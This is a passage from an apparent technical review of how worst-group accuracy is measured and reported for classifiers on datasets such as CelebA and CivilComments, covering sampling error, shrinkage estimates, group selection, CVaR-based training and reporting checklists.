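| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues also trained a model to predict which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. The smallest age band, over 85, made up only 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people. Ordinary bootstrap intervals suggested that the true positive rate differed between races and between age bands. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data were compatible with no difference.

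The correction applies to the variance, so it does not directly repair worst-group accuracy. The variance also does not show which group is worst, or whether the unusual groups are above or below average. Bootstrapping the minimum does not remove the error either. In the earlier example of 16 groups of 180, the measured minimum averages 75%, and the minimum in the bootstrap samples would average between 72% and 73%, even further from the true 80%.

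### Making the groups larger

More test data is the most direct remedy. When Koh and colleagues adapted CivilComments for WILDS, they tripled the size of the test set by moving articles and their comments into it from the original training data. They also merged ten of the original identity labels into two. "LGBTQ" combines five labels for sexual orientation and gender, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and a label for any remaining religion. They dropped the label for psychiatric or mental illness because it had too few comments.

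After these changes, every identity had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, had 520. ERM's accuracy on this group was 57.4%, with a sampling error of about ±4.3 points. With a third as many comments, the error would have been about ±7.4 points.

Even so, it remains somewhat uncertain which group is worst. The group DRO model that used only the toxicity label in training had an accuracy of 69.2% on toxic comments that mention Christians and 72.0% on those that mention other religions. The sampling errors are about ±2.5 and ±3.9 points, so a new set of comments could well reverse the order. Koh and colleagues consider accuracies on intersections of identities difficult to estimate from this dataset, and suggest generating extra comments from templates.

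The same approach could work for CelebA. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within ±3 points takes about 680 independent images. Moving 500 of the 1,387 blond men from the training set to the test set would bring the test group to that size. But it would also remove more than a third of the smallest training group and make new scores incomparable with old ones.

In one experiment, *HSFM* instead cuts every CelebA test group to 100 images so that the groups are equally large. ERM classifies 50% of the worst group correctly, and the new method 81%. At this sample size, the confidence intervals are about 40–60% and 72–87%. The improvement is too large to attribute to sampling error, but a five-point difference would not be.

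### Borrowing information from other groups

When more data is not available, a statistical model can use related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Herlihy and colleagues developed this idea for intersections of race, age and gender among hospital patients with diabetes. Their evaluation sample of 5,000 patients had 32 of these intersectional groups. Eight had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Of the 620 women over 80, six were Hispanic.

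Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's score from its characteristics. These include an indicator for each race, age band and gender, one for each of the 32 combinations, and averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits. It chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

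Here $Z_a$ is the measured score of group $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is its sampling variance and $\phi^a$ is its list of characteristics. Dividing by the variance gives precise measurements more influence. The penalty $\lambda$ controls how much information the groups share. If $\lambda$ is zero, the method returns the measured scores unchanged, and if $\lambda$ is very large, it gives every group the same score. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data left out of the fit.

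One test treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Structured regression came much closer to the true values than measuring each group separately did, especially for groups of at most 25. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

Even with a 20% reduction, the interval for a group of 25 with 80% accuracy would be about ±13 points, down from ±16. Two much older methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimation, improved the estimates by a similar amount, so the benefit comes mainly from pulling uncertain scores towards the average. The tests covered hospital records and speech recognition, not images.

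Pulling scores towards the average makes an extreme minimum less likely, but it can also conceal a real failure. The empirical Bayes estimate moves a score from the overall average $\mu$ towards the measured value by a fraction that depends on group size:

$$\hat\mu_a = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a-\mu)$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores. Suppose the average is 80%, $\tau$ is 5 points, and a model gets half the images in one group right. With 180 images, the estimate for that group is 58%. With ten images it is 76%, which looks unremarkable. If the model really is right only half the time on that group, the adjusted score is much more misleading than the raw one.

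### Choosing a group before scoring it

The minimum is biased when a researcher uses the same data to select the worst group and to measure it. Selecting the group on one set of images and measuring it on another avoids this. The second measurement is unbiased for the selected group, although that group may not be the true worst. Splitting CelebA's 180 blond men in half would make the interval about 1.4 times as wide, so selecting the group on the validation set is better.

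In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) builds this rule into an audit of subpopulations. The auditor fixes the groups and the method before the final scoring, and corrects the confidence bounds for the number of groups. The audit mainly measures how much evidence for the label remains after removing what a nuisance such as the background could explain, but these precautions apply equally to accuracy.

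In the Waterbirds experiment, Mansouri used validation data to pick, from the groups that the model classified well, the one where evidence about the bird overlapped most with evidence about the background. In all five training runs, this was waterbirds on water. Mansouri then pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on other water backgrounds and 40.6% on land. Mansouri chose the group before measuring this 52.6-point drop, so the drop was not picked as the largest of several noisy results. Picking the candidate group with the lowest validation accuracy would have led to the same choice, so the experiment supports choosing the group before the test more than it supports the overlap measure. The ±1.4-point interval again covers only variation between training seeds.

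Correcting for the number of groups also gives a valid interval for worst-group accuracy. With four groups, a Bonferroni correction uses 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones, so that all four contain their true values at least about 95% of the time. When they do, the true worst-group accuracy lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. For Alavi's models on CelebA, this gives 36–54% for ERM and 81–93% for group DRO. The intervals widen as the number of groups grows. At 80% accuracy, the interval for a group of 180 images is about ±7 points with 4 groups, ±9 with 16 and ±10 with 72.

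The lower limit on a group's accuracy may be low only because the group is small. As Mansouri points out for the audit's own bounds, a low limit does not prove that the true accuracy is low.

### Groups too small to measure

Many evaluations exclude small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing performance across groups, lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits prevent a handful of images from determining the score, but people with rare combinations of attributes are often those a fairness evaluation is meant to protect. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may marginalise them further, and Herlihy and colleagues make the same criticism of merging them into categories such as "other".

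Merging groups can hide a severe failure, as with coarse racial categories. If 50 of the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions concerned Hindus, and the group DRO model caught only 20% of those, its 72% accuracy on the merged group would not reveal the failure. Koh and colleagues had some reason to think dropping mental illness was harmless, since their baseline models seemed more accurate on it than on the other identities, but that accuracy was estimated from the same small sample that led them to drop it.

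Taking the minimum over every group, however small, is not a good solution either. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that ignoring estimation error causes false alarms and missed harms. A false alarm about a group of ten images can divert attention and training effort from a larger group with a real problem.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that tests on very small groups often miss real gaps. In its simulations, a real gap of 15 points was detectable in about 9% of runs with a group of 5 people and about 95% with a group of 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the sample is too small to confirm a gap, and publishing the group's size and raw results. Where there is reason to suspect harm, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how people make decisions with it.

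A minimum size is therefore reasonable for deciding which groups count towards the headline score, but not which groups appear in the results. Listing a small group with its count and interval shows readers how uncertain the estimate of the model's performance on that group is. Later studies can also pool those counts with their own, which they cannot do if the first study merged or dropped the group.

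## How the choice of groups changes reported results

Researchers can use groups to train models, to choose among the trained models, and to score the chosen model. Each use can change the published worst-group accuracy, and a paper may use different groups for each or omit them from some. Zhai and colleagues trained their CelebA models without group labels but used their sixteen groups for both selection and scoring.

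### Which group sets the minimum

These are their main CelebA results, averaged over ten training runs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst of 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| CVaR-DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| χ²-DRO | 83.9% | 67.8% |
| χ²-DORO | 82.2% | 68.3% |

χ²-DRO, like CVaR, ignores examples with low loss, but it weights the others by how far their loss exceeds a threshold. The DORO versions first discard the examples with the very highest loss.

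Zhai and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual groups, so readers have to infer which group produced each minimum. For ERM, the most likely group is blond men. It can't be blond people with straight hair, because the model classified about 80% of them correctly.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, the paper that introduced the JTT method, give ERM's accuracy on each of the usual four groups: 47.2% for blond men, 89.1% for blond women, 95.1% for non-blond women and 99.3% for non-blond men. Suppose that accuracy on blond people depended only on their sex. The accuracy on any other blond group would then lie between 47.2% and 89.1%, depending on its share of men. The training set has only 1,387 blond men, which limits that share:

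| Blond group | Training images | Largest possible share of men | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4,037 | 34% | 75% |
| Straight hair | 5,178 | 27% | 78% |
| Not attractive | 7,259 | 19% | 81% |
| Wavy hair | 11,342 | 12% | 84% |
| Attractive | 17,008 | 8% | 86% |
| Young | 20,230 | 7% | 86% |

None of these is close to 53.9%. Old blond people could be the worst group only if age had a large effect of its own. Blond men are therefore probably ERM's worst group, and if so, adding the twelve groups did not change its worst-group score.

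This inference is less reliable for the other methods. CVaR, χ²-DRO and χ²-DORO each misclassify at least 3,200 test images on average. The test set has only 2,660 images of blond people, so these models must misclassify many non-blond people as blond.

Three of the worst-group figures are not multiples of 1/1,800, so they can't be averages over the 180 blond men. All three belong to χ²-DRO or χ²-DORO. Some other group must have been the worst in at least one run behind each figure. It could be non-blond women, one of the usual four groups, or an added group such as non-blond people with wavy hair. Added groups are more likely to affect the worst-group figure after a training method has improved accuracy on blond men.

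### Sixteen-group and four-group scores

For a given model, adding groups can't raise the worst-group score, yet ERM scores higher in Zhai and colleagues' sixteen-group results than in any of the four-group results below. The table also includes a CVaR result from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026).

| Paper | Groups | ERM average | ERM worst group | CVaR average | CVaR worst group |
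|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues (2021) | 16 | 95.0% | 53.9% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | 4 | 95.6% | 47.2% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) | 4 | 95.4% | 46.9% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Luo and colleagues (2026) | 4 | 95.5% | 44.6% | – | – |
| *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) | 4 | – | – | 95.1% | 62.2% |

These experiments also differ in many other ways. Zhai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 400 images, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a larger version, ResNet-50, for up to 50 epochs in batches of 128. They used different learning rates and penalties on large parameters. For CVaR, Zhai and colleagues trained on the worst 10% of the data and Liu and colleagues on the worst 0.85%.

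The three ERM scores with four groups, all from ResNet-50 networks, range only from 44.6% to 47.2%. Zhai and colleagues report a score almost 7 points above the highest of these. The twelve extra groups can't have raised it, so something else must explain the increase. A comparison between papers can't show whether the extra groups lowered the score. Testing that would require scoring the same trained models on both lists of groups, as in the CivilComments comparison of 16 and 72 groups.

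Models with similar worst-group scores can also have very different average scores. The two CVaR results with four groups, from 2021 and 2026, differ by only about two points on the worst group, but their average scores differ by almost 13 points, or about 2,500 test images.

Simplifying a method can also change its score a lot. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features of a trained network and retrains only its last layer, on validation images balanced across the groups. Luo and colleagues list its published score on CelebA as 88.3%, but they got 62.8% when they ran a simplified version in one experiment. They balanced the groups by randomly discarding images from the larger ones, which left 728 images. They left out two steps of the standard method, which are repeating this random selection and penalising large weights.

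### Choosing the model

Zhai and colleagues saved a model after every epoch and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They then tried three selection criteria that need no group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the chosen models across the sixteen test groups.

| Training method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by CVaR loss | Chosen by CVaR-DORO loss |
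|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

(CVaR and χ²-DRO score lower here than in the main results because all the methods in this table focus on the worst 20% of the data, which was not the best setting for those two.)

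Within each row, the training method and the test groups stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection. Choosing by average accuracy cuts CVaR-DORO's score from 72.2% to 45.4% and eliminates its 18-point lead over ERM. Its average accuracy rises from 92.9% to 95.6%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the model with the lower score was better.

Selection has such a large effect because worst-group accuracy changes a lot during training. In a related experiment, Zhai and colleagues found that its standard deviation across epochs was 8.6 points for ERM, 16.8 for CVaR-DORO and 21.5 for CVaR. With swings this large, stopping a few epochs earlier or later can affect the result more than the training method does.

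Even the 45.4% result benefits from group labels, because Zhai and colleagues chose CVaR-DORO's settings by worst-group accuracy. They kept those settings when they switched to average accuracy for choosing the epoch.

Liu and colleagues also chose the settings by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA then fell from 64.4% to 36.1% for CVaR and from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF. This choice typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, both of which help a network fit its training images more closely. Methods that give some images more weight tend to stop working in that case.

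Model selection may need only a few labelled images. Liu and colleagues cut the CelebA validation set to a twentieth of its size, leaving 993 images, of which about nine would be blond men. JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 81.1% using the full set. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set (119 images) was enough, but with a twentieth, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. Results from such small samples depend heavily on luck, so the CelebA result doesn't show that nine blond men are generally enough.

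The labels have to describe the right groups. Delzer and Bender used group labels from SpRAy to select models. SpRAy is an algorithm that looks for shortcuts by clustering maps of the image regions behind a model's predictions. On one dataset, Follicles, the validation scores had no meaningful relationship to the test scores, and selection was little better than picking a model at random. Delzer and Bender suggest that SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one they were testing.

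One might hope to avoid group labels by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the worst part of the validation set, whatever that part contains. This doesn't work. If a model gets a share $e$ of the images wrong, its accuracy on the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

because the worst fraction includes as many of the mistakes as fit. The result depends only on $e$, so it can never favour a model with lower average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues also cite a 2018 theorem by Hu and colleagues which implies that, without any assumption about the groups, no selection rule is provably better than average accuracy.

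Worst-class accuracy can be computed without group labels. It assumes that each group lies within a single class, as groups formed by crossing class with another attribute do. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests model selection by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, and uses worst-class accuracy for comparisons when no group labels are available.

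### Training on the worst-off fraction

CVaR does not need to know which group an image belongs to, but the list of groups still matters in theory, because it determines what fraction of the data to train on. Let $R_g$ be the average loss on group $g$ and $P(g)$ the group's share of the data. Then

$$\max_g R_g \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \qquad \text{if} \qquad \alpha = \min_g P(g)$$

Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the data in the smallest group. CVaR is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest losses, so no group of that size can have a higher average loss. A larger group must also include images with lower losses, so its average can't exceed CVaR either. Reducing CVaR far enough therefore guarantees a low average loss on every group.

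The value of $\alpha$ depends only on the smallest group's share of the data. On CelebA it is 0.85% for both the usual four groups and the sixteen, since blond men are the smallest group in both. It would be 4.5% if the groups were defined by hair colour and attractiveness, and 14.9%, the share of blond people, if they were defined by hair colour alone.

In practice, Zhai and colleagues found that much larger fractions worked better. When they varied $\alpha$ with DORO discarding 1% of the data, 25% gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Their highest worst-group accuracy overall, 72.2%, came from setting $\alpha$ to 20% and discarding 0.5%. Liu and colleagues tried 0.85%, 10%, 20% and 50% for plain CVaR on CelebA, and 0.85% did best on the validation set. These results are hard to reconcile because many other settings differed, but they show that the size of the smallest group is not a reliable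 guide to choosing $\alpha$.

The bound is loose because the images with the highest losses need not belong to any of the defined groups. With $\alpha$ at 0.85%, the highest-loss set is as large as the group of blond men, but Liu and colleagues found that it included only 13% of them, so about 1,200 of its 1,387 images showed someone else. JTT's set of misclassified images included nearly 95% of the blond men, but it was much larger, and blond men made up only 9.4% of it. Zhai and colleagues point out that the model with the lowest CVaR does not necessarily have the lowest worst-group loss.

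DORO discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with the highest loss, because some of those images are mislabelled. With batches of 400 images and the best settings, it drops the two images with the highest loss in each batch and trains on roughly the next 80. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the best $\varepsilon$, 0.5%, is close to the real noise level in CelebA. However, 0.5% of the training set is about 800 images, more than half the number of blond men. If images of blond men have higher loss than mislabelled images, DORO could discard the group it is supposed to help. The higher worst-group accuracy suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

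Zhai and colleagues prove a version of the bound that allows for such noise:

$$\max_g R_g \;\le\; \max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

Here $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the loss that DORO minimises, and $\sigma$ is a limit on the root-mean-square loss. With $\alpha$ at 0.85% and $\varepsilon$ at 0.5%, the second term is about 25$\sigma$. But a group of this size can't have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 11$\sigma$, so the theorem guarantees nothing new for CelebA.

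### Training on named groups

Methods that use group labels in training depend more directly on how the groups are defined. Liu and colleagues tested a simple baseline that separates images where the shortcut gives the right answer from those where it doesn't, and gives the second set more weight. On CelebA, the second set consists of blond men and non-blond women. The baseline's worst-group accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, which used no group labels in training.

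The group sizes explain most of this disappointing result. The supposed minority set contains 45% of the training images, and 98% of the people in it are non-blond women. Giving the set more weight therefore mainly increases the influence of non-blond women, who were already the largest of the four groups. Treating blond men as a separate group avoids this problem. Alloula and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained on groups that did not combine the confounder with the label.

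Group DRO was not designed for overlapping groups, so for CivilComments, Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups that don't overlap, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities. They still scored it on the standard sixteen groups, where it reached 69.9%. A reader who saw only the description of the test groups would not know that training used different ones.

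### Every subpopulation above a given size

An alternative to naming groups is to consider all of them at once. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a model could do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The evaluator chooses $\alpha$ and a set of attributes $Z$, which may include continuous ones such as age. If $\mu(Z)$ is the model's average loss on examples with attributes $Z$, the measure is

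$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q} \ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\left[\mu(Z)\right]$$

where $Q$ ranges over all subpopulations of at least that size. This equals the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$. Training with CVaR ranks individual examples by their loss, whereas this measure ranks combinations of attributes by their average loss.

That average is not directly observable, since many combinations occur only once in the data. Li and colleagues estimate $W_\alpha$ as follows:

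1. Split the evaluation data into parts and set one aside.
2. On the remaining parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from $Z$.
3. On the part set aside, average the predicted losses over the fraction $\alpha$ where they are highest.
4. Correct this average using the difference between actual and predicted losses in that fraction.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

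An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a subpopulation size can instead set the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest size $\alpha$ at which the model meets it. The model then performs acceptably on every subpopulation above that size.

The main argument for this approach is that it avoids guessing in advance which intersection will do badly. Li and colleagues studied models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. On the worst 5% of patients, defined using all the available features, the loss was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well on these patients as three alternatives, including two more complex ones.

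Li and colleagues also tested whether the measure could help choose an image classifier. They compared four models on FMoW, the satellite-image dataset, using only images from before 2013, then checked the models on images from 2016 onwards. One model, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after further training. The other three are networks first trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy in Africa, later images |
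|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The four models had nearly the same accuracy on the earlier images. DenseNet trained with IRM had the best average loss on those images but the lowest accuracy on the later ones. CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the worst-case measure, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ shrank, and also did best on the later images. This result is encouraging, but it is only one correct choice among four models. Earlier studies had already found CLIP unusually robust, so an informed developer might have picked it anyway.

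The usual objection is that such a measure is too pessimistic. Li and colleagues themselves call it conservative. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* makes the same criticism of training methods that guard against every possible reweighting of the data, because the worst set may be contrived, such as a collection of randomly mislabelled images that have nothing else in common. Whether this criticism applies to an evaluation depends on $Z$. The next table shows the worst-case accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ERM model on CelebA for three choices of $Z$, calculated from the four group accuracies above and the test group sizes.

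| Smallest subpopulation considered | $Z$ = hair colour | $Z$ = sex and hair colour | $Z$ = the whole image and its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (the share of blond men) | 86% | 47% | 0% |
| 5% | 86% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 86% | 85% | 55% |
| 20% | 90% | 89% | 78% |

At a subpopulation size of 5%, the same model scores from 10% to 86%, depending on the attributes chosen. In the last column, the worst subpopulation is just a collection of the model's mistakes, so the score adds no information beyond average accuracy. The evaluator no longer has to list groups but still has to choose the attributes, and that choice affects the result just as much.

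Including the target label in the group definition can also change the results. On FMoW, adding it to $Z$ considerably raised the worst-case loss for every model, because some types of land use are much harder to recognise than others.

The middle column also shows that the measure can hide poor performance on a small group. At 5%, blond women outnumber blond men in the worst subpopulation by more than four to one, so the score is 82% even though the model misses over half of the men.

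A high worst-case loss is also hard to act on, because it shows that the model does badly on some subpopulation without identifying which one. The evaluator can check which attributes lead to a high predicted loss, but these may be complicated combinations with no obvious name. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models when nobody knows which groups matter. A developer who wants to fix a model will usually need named groups as well.

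### What a paper needs to report

Two worst-group accuracies reported on the same dataset may not be comparable. *CIFA* (2026), which audits face classifiers using groups that combine demographic attributes with context, reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on CelebA before any attempt to improve it. That is higher than group DRO's usual score on the blond-hair task. The groups are different, and the target label probably is too, since *CIFA* reports an overall accuracy of 98.9%, compared with about 95.5% for blond-hair models.

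Group size also affects reported results. In another CelebA comparison, *CIFA* reports an increase in worst-group accuracy from 90.57% to 92.45%. These percentages match 48 and 49 correct answers out of 53, so if the worst group has 53 images, the improvement is one more correctly classified image.

Datasets with the same task and the same four groups can still differ in group sizes. *HSFM* uses two versions of CelebA. One balances the blond and non-blond classes, although only 15% of the standard training images show blond people. The other, CelebA\*, is smaller, and its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. Non-blond women are the largest group in the standard training set but one of the two smallest in CelebA\*, so a model trained on CelebA\* can learn a much stronger link between sex and hair colour.

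Some comparisons also reuse scores from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues copied group DRO's CelebA score of 88.9% from Sagawa and colleagues instead of training the model again. The same score appears in the 2026 results of Luo and colleagues and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. When a score is copied, any difference in training or selection becomes part of the apparent difference between methods.

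The most useful addition to a paper is a table with the size and accuracy of every group. If Zhai and colleagues had printed their sixteen accuracies, anyone could have read off the four-group score. Accuracies for full intersections would be more useful still. For others to compare its worst-group accuracy, a paper should give:

- the target label, the attributes and the rule for combining them, including what happens to images that fit no group
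- the number of images in each group, separately for training, validation and testing
- the accuracy on each group, and which group is the worst in each run
- any group labels used in training and, separately, any used to choose the settings or the final epoch
- the network, how it was pretrained, the number of runs, and whether the minimum comes before or after averaging over them
- the average accuracy, and how much each group counts towards it
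- which results come from new experiments and which from earlier papers
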